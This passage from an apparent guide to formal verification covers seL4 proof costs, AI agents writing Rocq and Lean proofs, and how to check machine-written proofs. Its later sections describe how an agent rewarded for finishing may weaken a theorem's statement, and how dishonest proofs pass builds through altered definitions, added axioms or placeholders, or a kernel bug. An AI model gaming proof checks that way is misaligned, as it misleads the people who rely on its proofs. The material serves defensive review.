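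Costs in dollars are even less reliable. Klein gives about $700 per line of C for the 25 person-years, while the 2014 paper gives $362 for the 22.7. For 8,700 lines, those figures imply about $240,000 and $140,000 per person-year, so the two papers must use different labor costs or line counts. Both compare their figure with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. The 2009 paper gave the rule of thumb as $10,000, which the 2014 paper corrects as "an embarrassing typo".

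### Where the effort went

The table below breaks down the 20.5 person-years. The team estimated that invariants took 80 per cent of the work on the proof between the two specifications, so the table applies that share to the proof's 8 person-years.

| Work | Person-years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, libraries and the framework for reasoning about C | 9 | 44% |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 | 2% |
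| Invariants | about 6.4 | 31% |
| Rest of the proof between the two specifications | about 1.6 | 8% |
| Proof from the executable specification to C | 3 | 15% |

The 2 per cent for specifications is misleadingly low. The executable specification took almost no extra work because it came from the Haskell prototype, and the 2 person-years spent on that prototype are counted as kernel development. The proof connecting the two specifications then required about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these changes fixed bugs in the design or algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier.

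Invariants took a lot of work because the team had to prove that every operation in the kernel preserved each one. To prove that a list stayed well formed, for example, they had to show that no other code could damage it by writing through a stray pointer. There were more than 150 invariants, and many depended on one another.

Deleting objects is a good example. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must make sure that nothing still refers to an object in it. Searching all memory for references would be too slow, so the kernel checks whether any other capability descends from the block's capability (a pointer with access rights attached). This local check is enough because of three facts: every object that refers to others has a capability to it somewhere, every capability to an object in the block descends from the block's own capability, and whenever one object refers to another,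 the second leads back to the first. So if the block's capability has no descendants, the objects in the block refer to nothing, and therefore nothing refers to them. The check is a simple pointer comparison, but the team had to prove that every operation in the kernel preserves all three facts.

The proof from the executable specification to C took less work because it could reuse these invariants. It uncovered 144 defects in the C code, after testing and student projects had found 16. Most were simple mistakes. For example, one piece of code checked the interrupt controller's result against NULL, but the controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active.

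Later proofs also took less work. The proof that programs cannot change data without authorisation took 7.4 person-months, because the team could prove this property for the abstract specification and transfer it to the C code by refinement. They estimated that a direct proof about the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

### Repairing the proof after a change

A verified program continues to cost money, because every change can break its proof. The seL4 team reruns its proofs automatically after each change to the code, which shows which parts need repair. The two main seL4 papers give these examples:

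| Change | Proof repair | Reason for the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small optimisation, about a day's coding | 2–3 days | The kernel's behaviour stayed the same |
| System call that combines existing calls, a day's coding | Under a week | It hardly interacts with other features |
| New scheduling method | 9 person-months | It needed a new invariant across the whole kernel |
| Single-use "reply" capabilities, under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year | They broke existing invariants |
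| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces, several person-months' work | 1.5–2 person-years | They needed many new invariants |

The size of a change does not reliably predict how much work it takes to repair the proof. Adding reply capabilities was a small change, but it took 17 per cent of the original proof effort because the kernel now created and deleted capabilities in places where the old invariants did not allow it.

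The work of re-verifying code also affects which improvements reach users. The seL4 team does not re-verify every small gain, so in 2014 the verified version of seL4's message passing took 227 processor cycles, while the fastest version took 188. However, verified code needs no fixes for implementation bugs, and such fixes are a large part of ordinary maintenance.

### Studies of size and effort

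The team later used its records to look for a way to predict effort. Klein and colleagues bring together three studies in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*.

One study compared the size of the specification with the size of the code for each function that seL4 offers to programs. The abstract specification and the C code grew together almost linearly, with a correlation of 0.92. Function points, a standard measure of software size based on requirements, hardly correlated with the amount of code (0.19).

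Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) studied nine projects related to seL4 and found that effort in person-weeks grows linearly with lines of proof. This held for both projects and individuals, although the rates differed considerably.

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, found a steeper relationship, in which proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. They analysed 15,018 lemmas with more than 215,000 lines of proof, from four parts of the seL4 verification and two other Isabelle projects, and the relationship held in all six. They measured a statement by the number of distinct definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly, and its proof by the number of lines, including the lemmas it uses. Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, gives an informal reason: proving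 n properties of k lines of code takes about n × k lines of proof, and larger systems usually have both more code and more properties to prove.

R², the share of the variation that the curve explains, initially ranged from 0.15 to 0.85. It rose to between 0.69 and 0.94 when the researchers ignored definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. Nobody knows which definitions those are until the proof is finished, so a planner cannot use the better measure directly.

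The curves also differ between projects. With unused definitions removed, the coefficient of the squared term was 0.006 for seL4's access control proof and 4.1 for a proof about a logic solver, nearly 700 times as much. A later study of about 200 entries in Isabelle's public proof archive found a good quadratic fit for only about 50, though proofs about software were the most common kind among those 50. No such formula will work for every program. Matichuk imagines 100,000 lines of complicated code whose main function returns at once without running any of it. The proof would be trivial, even though the code would look like a lot of work to verify.

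### Why the proof-to-code ratio misleads

Papers on verified systems often divide lines of proof by lines of code and treat a lower ratio as progress. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, calls this a meaningless metric in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), mainly because it ignores how much was proved. Suppose the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in order and have the right length. Wrong functions can satisfy this specification. Also requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, gives a far stronger result, but the ratio gets worse because the proof becomes much longer while the code stays the same.

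Heiser also objects that comparing proof-to-code ratios makes sense only if proof size grows linearly with code size, and work by Matichuk and colleagues suggests that it does not. He published the full sizes behind one paper's comparison, in thousands of lines, but withheld the names of two systems.

| System | Proof tool | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Isabelle | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 |
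| CertiKOS | Coq | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 |
| SeKVM | Coq | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6 |
| Ironclad | Dafny | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 5 |
| Unnamed | Verus | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 |
| Unnamed | Verus | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2 |

Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to automatic solvers, so their users write less of it. Heiser thinks such tools are far from being able to verify anything as complex as seL4.

Heiser has a stake in this, because seL4 has the worst ratio in the table, but his argument about specifications is sound. His own data give less support to his alternative, which compares proof size with the square of specification size. A curve through seL4 predicts 20,000 lines of proof for SeKVM, close to the actual 24,000, but only 13,000 for CertiKOS, which has 95,000. Heiser acknowledges that the square of code size fits all three systems better, but he dismisses that comparison because code size does not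 reflect what was proved. Three systems are too few to show which measure is better.

A useful report of proof effort gives the sizes of the code, specification and proof separately, lists the properties the specification covers, and breaks down the person-years by activity. Comparisons should be limited to systems with similar specifications and tools.

### Estimating a project by hand

Suppose a team wants to prove a small kernel correct in Isabelle, and its draft specification has 2,450 lines, half as many as seL4's. If only the code exists, dividing its length by 1.8, the ratio in seL4, gives a rough length for the specification. The estimate then goes as follows:

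1. **Proof size.** Half the specification means a quarter of the proof: 165,000 × (2,450 / 4,900)² ≈ 41,000 lines.
2. **Proof effort.** The seL4 team wrote 165,000 lines in 11 person-years, or 15,000 a year. At that rate, 41,000 lines take about 2.75 person-years.
3. **Specification.** Half of seL4's 0.5 person-years is 0.25, which brings the total to 3.
4. **Tools and libraries.** These cost nothing extra if the team can use seL4's as they are, and up to 9 person-years if it has to build its own.
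5. **Changes.** One fundamental change and one large new feature, at seL4's rates of 17 and 32 per cent of the proof effort, add about 1.3 person-years.

The result is a little over 4 person-years with existing tools and about 13 without them.

The estimate of 2.75 person-years for the proof alone is much less certain than these calculations make it appear. If the curve were as wrong as it is for CertiKOS, the proof would take about 20 person-years. If effort grew in proportion to the specification rather than to its square, it would take 5.5. A team as experienced as seL4's might need only 1.5, since that team expected to cut its own effort from 11 person-years to 6.

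The best way to narrow the range is to take one typical operation from specification to finished proof and replace seL4's rates with the team's own. The operation should touch the system's main data structures, because an isolated one would not show how much work the invariants take. Until the team has run this trial, the estimate is good enough to reject a plan for two people and six months, but not to quote a price. *Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering*, published in 2024, offers a more detailed planning method that does not rely on earlier similar projects, but its evaluation covers only one kernel.

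## Having learned provers write the proofs

Since about 2025, language models have been able to write machine-checked proofs that used to take experts months. The kernel rejects every wrong proof, so a learned prover can guess any number of times, and a bad guess wastes only computing time. Learned provers differ mainly in how much of a proof they guess at once and what they do when the guess fails. The lemma `rev_acc l a = rev l ++ a`, from the list-reversal example, is enough to show the main methods.

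### Hammers, tactic prediction and whole proofs

A hammer is a command that hands the current goal to automatic solvers. Isabelle's Sledgehammer is the best known, and Rocq has CoqHammer. Suppose a user has started the induction and reached the second case:

```
hypothesis: rev_acc t b = rev t ++ b, for every b
goal:       rev_acc t (x :: a) = (rev t ++ [x]) ++ a
```

The hammer picks library facts that look relevant, often several hundred, and translates them and the goal into the solvers' simpler logic. If a solver finds a proof, its output shows which facts it needed. Here those are the hypothesis, the definition of ++ and its associativity. The hammer then uses the assistant's own tactics to rebuild the proof from these few facts, and the kernel checks it.

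Hammers save a lot of routine work, but the solvers they call seldom use induction. A hammer would probably not start this proof, and it would not find the stronger statement that the proof needs.

Next-tactic prediction can start an induction because a trained model proposes each step. The system gives the model the current goal, and the model returns a ranked list of tactics. The system runs the most promising one in the proof assistant and repeats the process on the remaining goals until none are left, backing up when it gets stuck. At the start of the example, the model might propose both "induction l" and "intros l a". The second fixes the accumulator too early and leads to a dead end, but a search that kept the first can return to it. With ten suggestions at each of seven steps, there are ten million possible scripts, so the search needs a good ranking.

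In whole-proof generation, a language model writes the complete proof script at once. The proof assistant runs the script and reports the first error. To repair a failed script, the model receives the script and the error, then writes a new one. Whole-proof generation needs far fewer calls to the model than a step-by-step search, but repair is important because one wrong name can make an otherwise good script fail.

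The early systems ASTactic and Baldur performed much worse than current ones. CoqGym, published in 2019, is a large collection of Coq proofs for training and testing. According to Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, the next-tactic system ASTactic proved 12.2 per cent of 13,137 CoqGym theorems without a hammer. Baldur, a whole-proof system from 2023, proved 47.9 per cent of 6,336 Isabelle theorems, and 65.7 per cent when combined with Thor, an earlier system that calls a hammer.

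### Retrieval and decomposition

The example proof uses a library lemma called app_assoc. If a model writes the wrong name for the lemma, or a name from another version of the library, the script will fail. Retrieval systems search the library for lemmas and earlier proofs that resemble the current goal and add them to the model's input. Rango, a 2025 system that combined retrieval with step-by-step prediction, proved 32.0 per cent of 10,396 theorems from Coq projects. An agent that can open files searches the source code itself.

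Decomposition splits a hard statement into easier ones that the prover can tackle separately. The list-reversal proof does this by establishing the general lemma first and then setting the accumulator to []. Choosing the easier statements is the difficult part, since each must be true and together they must imply the goal.

The largest example so far comes from mathematics. Anthropic used dozens of agents running its language model Claude to write a Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed for such projects.

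Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each theorem statement to the statements its proof relies on. Agents use the graph to choose what to prove next, so they don't have to remember the whole project. A description of each statement in ordinary language helps them find results they can reuse. The platform also stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation.

### Coding agents that loop against the checker

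A general coding agent can use all of these methods without having to follow any one of them. Kan and colleagues built a system called Aria that gives a complete lemma to Claude Code and leaves the strategy to the agent. The model was Claude Opus 4.7, which has no special training for Rocq. For each lemma, Aria works as follows:

1. The agent receives the name of the lemma. It reads the statement, the definitions and the earlier lemmas in the source files, and writes a proof.
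2. Automatic checks block edits that add new axioms or imports, or that use "Admitted", a command that accepts a lemma without a proof. They also block shell commands that delete files or build the project, since a faulty build could leave behind files that a person would have to clear up.
3. Rocq runs the proof one step at a time. Some tactics search forever, so Aria stops any step after 300 seconds.
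4. If a step fails, the agent receives the line number, the error message and the goal that was open at that point. It continues in the same conversation, with its earlier attempts still in view, and can retry up to 30 times.
5. Once Rocq accepts the proof and Aria has confirmed that no target lemma has changed or disappeared, a second agent rewrites the proof in the library's style. Rocq then checks it again.

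The open goal in step 4 is often what the agent needs most. Suppose a proof of P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P ends by using the hypothesis P where the goal is Q. The report identifies the faulty step and shows that Q still needs a proof, whereas a message saying only that the proof failed would be of little help.

The main test used Iris, a Rocq library for proving programs correct when several threads share memory. Such proofs must account for every order in which the threads might act, and an expert can spend hours or days on a single lemma. Kan and colleagues deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules, kept the statements, and had Aria write new proofs. Aria proved all of them, and it also proved every statement in three further tests.

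| Test | Lemmas, all proved | Proved at first attempt | Most retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core modules (Rocq) | 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| Rust's standard libraries, built on Iris (Rocq) | 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang, a library about regular languages (Rocq) | 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| Parts of Iris not yet translated to Lean (Lean) | 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

Earlier systems had proved barely one in eight of the reglang theorems. Kan and colleagues conclude that fixed proof strategies are unnecessary and even limit the model. Comparing Aria with the earlier systems doesn't establish this, because Aria also used a much newer model than most of them.

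The agents had no network access, but Iris has been public since 2015, so the model's training data may have included the original proofs. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial one-line proofs, Aria's proofs differ from the originals. The Lean test is better evidence because nobody had written those proofs in Lean, although Rocq versions existed.

A more important limit of the test is that the Iris developers had already done much of the difficult work by choosing the definitions and finding the lemmas, including the strengthened statements that make inductions succeed. In the list-reversal example, this would be like giving the agent rev_acc_app and asking only for the proof script. Aria's results show that an agent can write the proofs for a well-designed library, which is easier than verifying a new program from scratch.

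Kan and colleagues also recommend splitting a development into smaller lemmas. Aria took an average of 97 seconds on each of the 72 lemmas in the Lean version of three Iris files, and 149 seconds on each of the 49 in the Rocq version. The total times were nearly the same, at 1.9 and 2.0 hours. Splitting seems to have made each proof more likely to succeed at the first attempt without saving much time overall, though the change of proof assistant may account for some of the difference.

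### Agents on new programs and proofs

The CertiCoq proof described earlier, which Claude Code wrote in days, came closer to verifying something new than Aria's tests did. Agents can also write the program along with its proof. In one case study, an agent received the requirements for an interpreter of the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. It separated the parts that handle input and output from those that only compute. For the computational parts, it wrote specifications, code and proofs in Rocq, then extracted ordinary code from them. It finished in less than 30 minutes without human help, producing 1,859 lines of Rocq and 2,848 lines of extracted code. On a larger scale, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a version of the compression library zlib that ten agents wrote and verified in Lean, though the bug was in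 Lean's runtime.

Existing programs are harder because nobody designed them for proof. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had agents work through CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. An agent first rewrites a C function in Lean, line by line, and tests the copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. It then proves theorems about the copy, and a second agent reviews the result. One such function computes how many numbers are in a range. For a positive step it returns

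1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step

where the division drops any remainder. For the range from 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3, this gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, for 0, 3, 6 and 9. The C code uses unsigned arithmetic, which wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so the Lean copy has to wrap around as well.

By November 2026 the reviewing agents had accepted 4,071 functions, which covered 16 per cent of CPython. The Lean code had grown to 613,318 lines with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The work also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. But the theorems are about the Lean copies, and only tests connect each copy to the C function that people run.

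### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

A project by Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem avoids this gap by proving properties of the compiled code itself. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software, meaning it runs the software on huge numbers of generated inputs to test it.

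Developers who want to fuzz a library write a small entry point that passes arbitrary bytes to it. A typical one in C looks like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function again and again with different data and reports any crash. The developers don't have to say what parse should return, only that it must cope with every input. This already amounts to a specification, and it saved the project from having to write a new one for each library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property that Claude proved, which in the notation used earlier is roughly:

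for all inputs d: size(d) < 64 MB ⇒ the program run on d exits normally

Exiting normally means the program does not crash, violate memory safety or fail an assertion. The number of inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

Assertions can make the result stronger than it looks. If an entry point compresses its input, decompresses it and asserts that the output matches the original, a proof that the assertion never fails shows that compression loses no data. But if the entry point only parses a file, the parser could return the wrong answer for every file and still satisfy the theorem.

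The theorems hold under these conditions:

| Condition | What the theorem leaves open |
|---|---|
| The program starts at one of the 239 entry points | Library functions that the entry point never calls |
| The input is smaller than 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| The program has a single thread | Faults that arise when threads interfere with each other |
| It is one static file, with its libraries built in | Programs that load shared libraries when they start |
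| It has a fixed memory budget | Behaviour with a different amount of memory |
| It runs on a model of RISC-V and Linux | Other processors, and errors in the model |

The same C source can behave differently on different processors. A char variable can normally hold negative numbers on x86 processors but not on RISC-V. A program that stores the byte 200 in a char and uses it to index a 256-element array reads element 200 on RISC-V. On x86, it tries to read element −56, which is outside the array. A proof about the RISC-V program is therefore good evidence about the C source, but it doesn't prove that the x86 program is safe.

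Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines, an average of roughly 750,000 per entry point. OpenNET's Russian news report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), describes a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions whose proof has about 600,000 lines, or more than 30 per instruction. The seL4 refinement proofs are much shorter, at 165,000 lines, and prove a much stronger property, so the length of a machine-written proof is a poor measure of how much it proves.

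The project took a few weeks. In that time, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In separate experiments, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for the format. Unlike the no-crash theorems, this proof concerns what the code computes.

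When Claude changed a library to fix a bug, a proof about the repaired code does not apply to copies that users installed before the fix. Anthropic has invited others to check the work and is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the trusted components that were not already public, and the specifications that Claude could not prove.

### A proof about an x86 program

Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the usual C library on Linux, but Anthropic and Theorem used musl, a simpler one. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a project to do similar proofs for x86 and glibc. Zellic, a security company, and V12 are using language models with guidance from human experts. They started in mid-September 2026 and published their first results at the end of October.

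Even a very simple program is complicated here because glibc runs a lot of code before the program's own code starts. It executes around ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. Some of this code calls strcmp, a function that compares strings. The musl version of strcmp has 14 instructions and 4 branches. On the processor the team used, glibc selects a heavily optimised version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps, all of which the proof has to cover.

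The team modeled x86 and Linux in Lean and proved a security property of a complete program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The program allocates memory and reads and writes data. They proved that every run that reaches its main function ends in a specified way. A run may instead crash or get stuck in glibc's start-up code, but they also proved limits on what the program can do before that, such as what it can write to its output.

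The theorem assumes the same processor as the team's test machine. Because glibc chooses a version of strcmp to suit the processor, a machine with a different processor might run code that the proof doesn't cover. The theorem also assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory and that nothing outside interferes with the program. Like the RISC-V proofs, it applies only to statically linked programs with a single thread, so it is still far from covering the shared libraries that ordinary programs load. Leip believes it is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete run of an x86 program built with glibc.

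### What still limits learned provers

Proofs on this scale take a lot of computing. Claude's proof of Fermat's last theorem took about six billion output tokens (the short pieces of text a language model writes), or around 460 for every line of the final proof and 200,000 for every theorem. At $25 per million tokens, this output would cost $150,000, and the text the agents had to read would add to the bill. Smaller projects cost far less. Aria's work on the Iris core took 380 hours of model time over 16 days on a flat-rate subscription. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to prove Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a well-known result in number theory, in three days.

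A few lemmas can take far longer than the average. Aria took 321 seconds per Iris lemma on average but 4.7 hours on the slowest, and one reglang lemma took 5.8 hours. The Iris module that needed the most retries for a single lemma had the lowest average time per lemma, so limiting retries does not reliably limit the time spent.

The size of machine-written proofs also makes them harder to maintain. Changes to the code break proofs, and those that Aria first produces can be awkward to repair because they are long and often depend on the exact order of the subgoals. Aria's rewriting step makes proofs shorter and less brittle, but it stops after two rounds even if the result still falls short of the library's style. Leip argues that proof size hardly matters because a computer checks the proofs and no human needs to look at them, but this holds only for trust in a finished proof.

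Results also depend on the model. Kan and colleagues ran Aria on 40 Iris lemmas with Claude Opus 4.7 and with Kimi K2.6, whose weights anyone can download. Both proved all 40, but Kimi took about seven times as long and sometimes needed many retries. On lemmas with proofs longer than about 50 lines, Kimi often failed even after 30 retries, while Claude wrote correct proofs of more than 200 lines. Newer models have come out since, so a team choosing one today should run a similar test on its own lemmas, including some with long proofs.

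People still guide most of the large projects, though they write less and less of the proofs. When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the tool could complete many complex proof steps but needed a human "project manager". Peng guided the Fermat proof with occasional instructions about which results to prove first. Aria's only human input was starting the run, but the Iris developers had already supplied the plan.

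For new software, people still mostly have to decide what to prove and which model of the program to prove it about. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this the new bottleneck. These decisions are easy to get wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications in a Lean benchmark arguably faulty.

A proof about the Monad blockchain is one example of how people and agents may divide the work. According to category.xyz, the developers wanted to prove that accounts always hold enough money to pay their transaction fees. They found the first bug while modelling the design in Rocq, before anyone had written the code. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and the developers expect that agents would now do more than 95 per cent of it. That would leave about a day of human work, but the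 estimate is a guess about a small proof whose model people had already worked out.

A team planning a larger project can have an agent write the proof in the one-operation trial recommended earlier. The team should write the specification itself but leave the agent to find the invariants, since supplying them would repeat the easier test that Aria passed. Besides tokens and model time, the team should record each time a person had to step in, because expert time is likely to be harder to find than computing time.

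## Judging a machine-written proof

Even after a proof assistant accepts a proof, the person who receives it has to check exactly what it proves and whether that is what they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, lists four questions: does the formal statement match the claim, does the code compile, does the code prove that statement, and is the proof valid? Software raises two more questions, which are whether a useless program would also meet the specification and whether the formal model matches the program that runs.

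How thoroughly to check a proof depends on who wrote it. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes a proof you wrote yourself, one from someone you trust, and one from someone who is trying to trick you. It is safest to treat an AI agent's proof as the third kind because, as Tolmach and Klaus point out, an agent rewarded for finishing has an incentive to weaken the statement being proved.

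### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Read the main theorem before any of the proof. Xena's example looks like Fermat's last theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c, n: n ≥ 3 ⇒ aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

A Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is false if it allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes this. Lean compiles the faulty version because it only defines a statement, but nobody can prove that statement.

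A mistake that makes a formal statement false usually comes to light when the prover fails, but one that makes the statement too weak is harder to notice because the prover can still succeed. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into formal statements. The test deliberately included the wrong step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). A translator called Kimina turned this into a Lean theorem in which x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never holds and the wrong step becomes provable. Requiring a proof that at least one input satisfies all the theorem's conditions can catch this kind of mistake.

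A formal statement can also be correct but express a different theorem from the paper's main one. Of the 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered more than this, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could wrongly assume that it did.

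Short statements can depend on long definitions. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state in Lean because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, already defines the zeta function, and experts have vetted that definition. The company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to judge because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since an error in a complete list of groups would probably make the theorem false. This reasoning doesn't apply to a claim such as "this program never crashes", because a careless definition of "crash" only makes the claim easier to prove.

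Compiling is also poor evidence that a statement is faithful. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that got 89.5 per cent of its graduate-level statements to compile, but only 60.5 per cent meant what they should.

### Does the code compile?

The next step is to build the project from source. Lean can run programs in the source while compiling it, so AI-written code belongs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot delete or change anything important. Building a large proof also requires a powerful machine. Xena's author ran out of memory on Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem and declined to vouch for it until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

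The build should use unmodified libraries, because an altered copy of Mathlib could give a familiar name a new meaning. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports a byte-for-byte comparison of all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones.

A successful build is weak evidence by itself that a proof is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The fault was in a function that extracts parts of text strings, not in the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny files that all build successfully. One contains a legitimate proof, five appear to prove 2 + 2 = 5, and one classifies 1 as a prime number. Sonny is a pseudonym, but anyone can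 rerun the files.

| Dishonest files | Trick | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Change a definition or type that the statement uses | Only reading the statement and its definitions |
| 2 | Add an axiom or leave a placeholder for the proof | Listing the axioms |
| 1 | Skip the kernel | Replaying the compiled proof through the kernel |

### Does the code prove that statement, and from which axioms?

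Nobody can check by eye that the theorem at the end of millions of lines is the one stated at the start. A reviewer can instead write the statement in a separate file that imports only a trusted library, with a placeholder for the proof. A tool called comparator then checks that the submitted project proves exactly this statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent comparison tools gave the same result.

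Comparator also takes a list of permitted axioms, normally Lean's standard three:

- propext: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- Quot.sound: when a type is formed by grouping related elements together, related elements become equal.
- Classical.choice: one can pick an element from any type that has one.

Lean's "#print axioms" command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, like Rocq's "Print Assumptions". *Introduction to Lean* explains that it also exposes unfinished proofs, because Lean records the placeholder "sorry" as an axiom. Any other axiom beyond Lean's standard three needs an explanation. For instance, a proof that relies on running compiled code adds an axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler. NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy* applies this check to a software project, L4YAML, permitting only the standard three axioms and requiring a termination proof for every function.

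Sometimes the prover has to supply a definition as well as a proof. Suppose the task is to decide whether a conjecture is true and to prove that the answer is equivalent to the conjecture. The prover could submit the conjecture as its "answer", which would make the proof trivial. The comparator documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever the prover fills in a definition. Filling in a definition is the normal case in software, because the definition an agent supplies is often the whole program.

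### Is the proof valid?

All the checks so far assume that the kernel works. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof had no placeholders, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False" and reported a kernel bug. According to Leonardo de Moura's account of 1 August, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

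The bug concerned types that refer to themselves through another type, such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees. To check such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If the original had a parameter that none of its values used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked what stood in its place. An expression that broke the typing rules could go there and lead to a proof of "False". Lean's ordinary front end catches such expressions, so an attacker had to write a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel, which an honest user is unlikely to do by accident.

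A dishonest proof, though, could use the bug to pass most of the checks above. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, a message to a security mailing list, Brossard (2026) stressed that the bug let a proof of 0 = 1 pass full kernel checking with no extra axioms. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release notice for the fix, adds that comparator did not stop it either.

Independent checkers remedy this by reading an exported copy of the proof, which is plain data, so they never run any of the project's code. That is enough to defeat some attacks. Earlier in July, Patrick Hulin and the model GPT-5.6 Sol had found a kernel bug that could be exploited only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel. *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) reported that comparator users were therefore safe.

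The checker nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did not have the Collatz bug. But a week-old version of it also accepted the false proof, because a different bug let through the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had already reported that second bug, and the current version had a fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

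So the false proof needed two unrelated bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date second checker would have stopped it. A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped, because it copied the official kernel's treatment of these types. According to the Lean Language Reference, nanoda accepted a false proof that relied on another bug, which Lean's developers fixed in August, but the developers believe lean4lean does not have that bug. It makes sense to run several up-to-date checkers, preferably ones written independently of each other.

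In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) attributes the run of bugs in 2026 to AI models becoming very good at finding them, although he has yet to see an agent try to exploit Lean without being asked. His response was con-leche, a checker with a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it also addresses doubts about Lean's logic itself. Con-leche is a Lean program, so its users still rely on Lean's compiler and runtime. It checked the Riemann proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds with 64 threads, while nanoda took almost 28 minutes with 80.

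A checker can stop without rejecting the proof. Older versions of con-leche stopped on the Riemann proof because they did not support one of its types. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

### Would a useless program meet the specification?

The compression library lean-zip passes the checks so far, and it shows what they leave out. Its main theorem, which kirancodes.me prints in full, amounts to this:

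for all data d and levels v: size(d) < 2³⁰ bytes ⇒ decompress(compress(d, v)) = d

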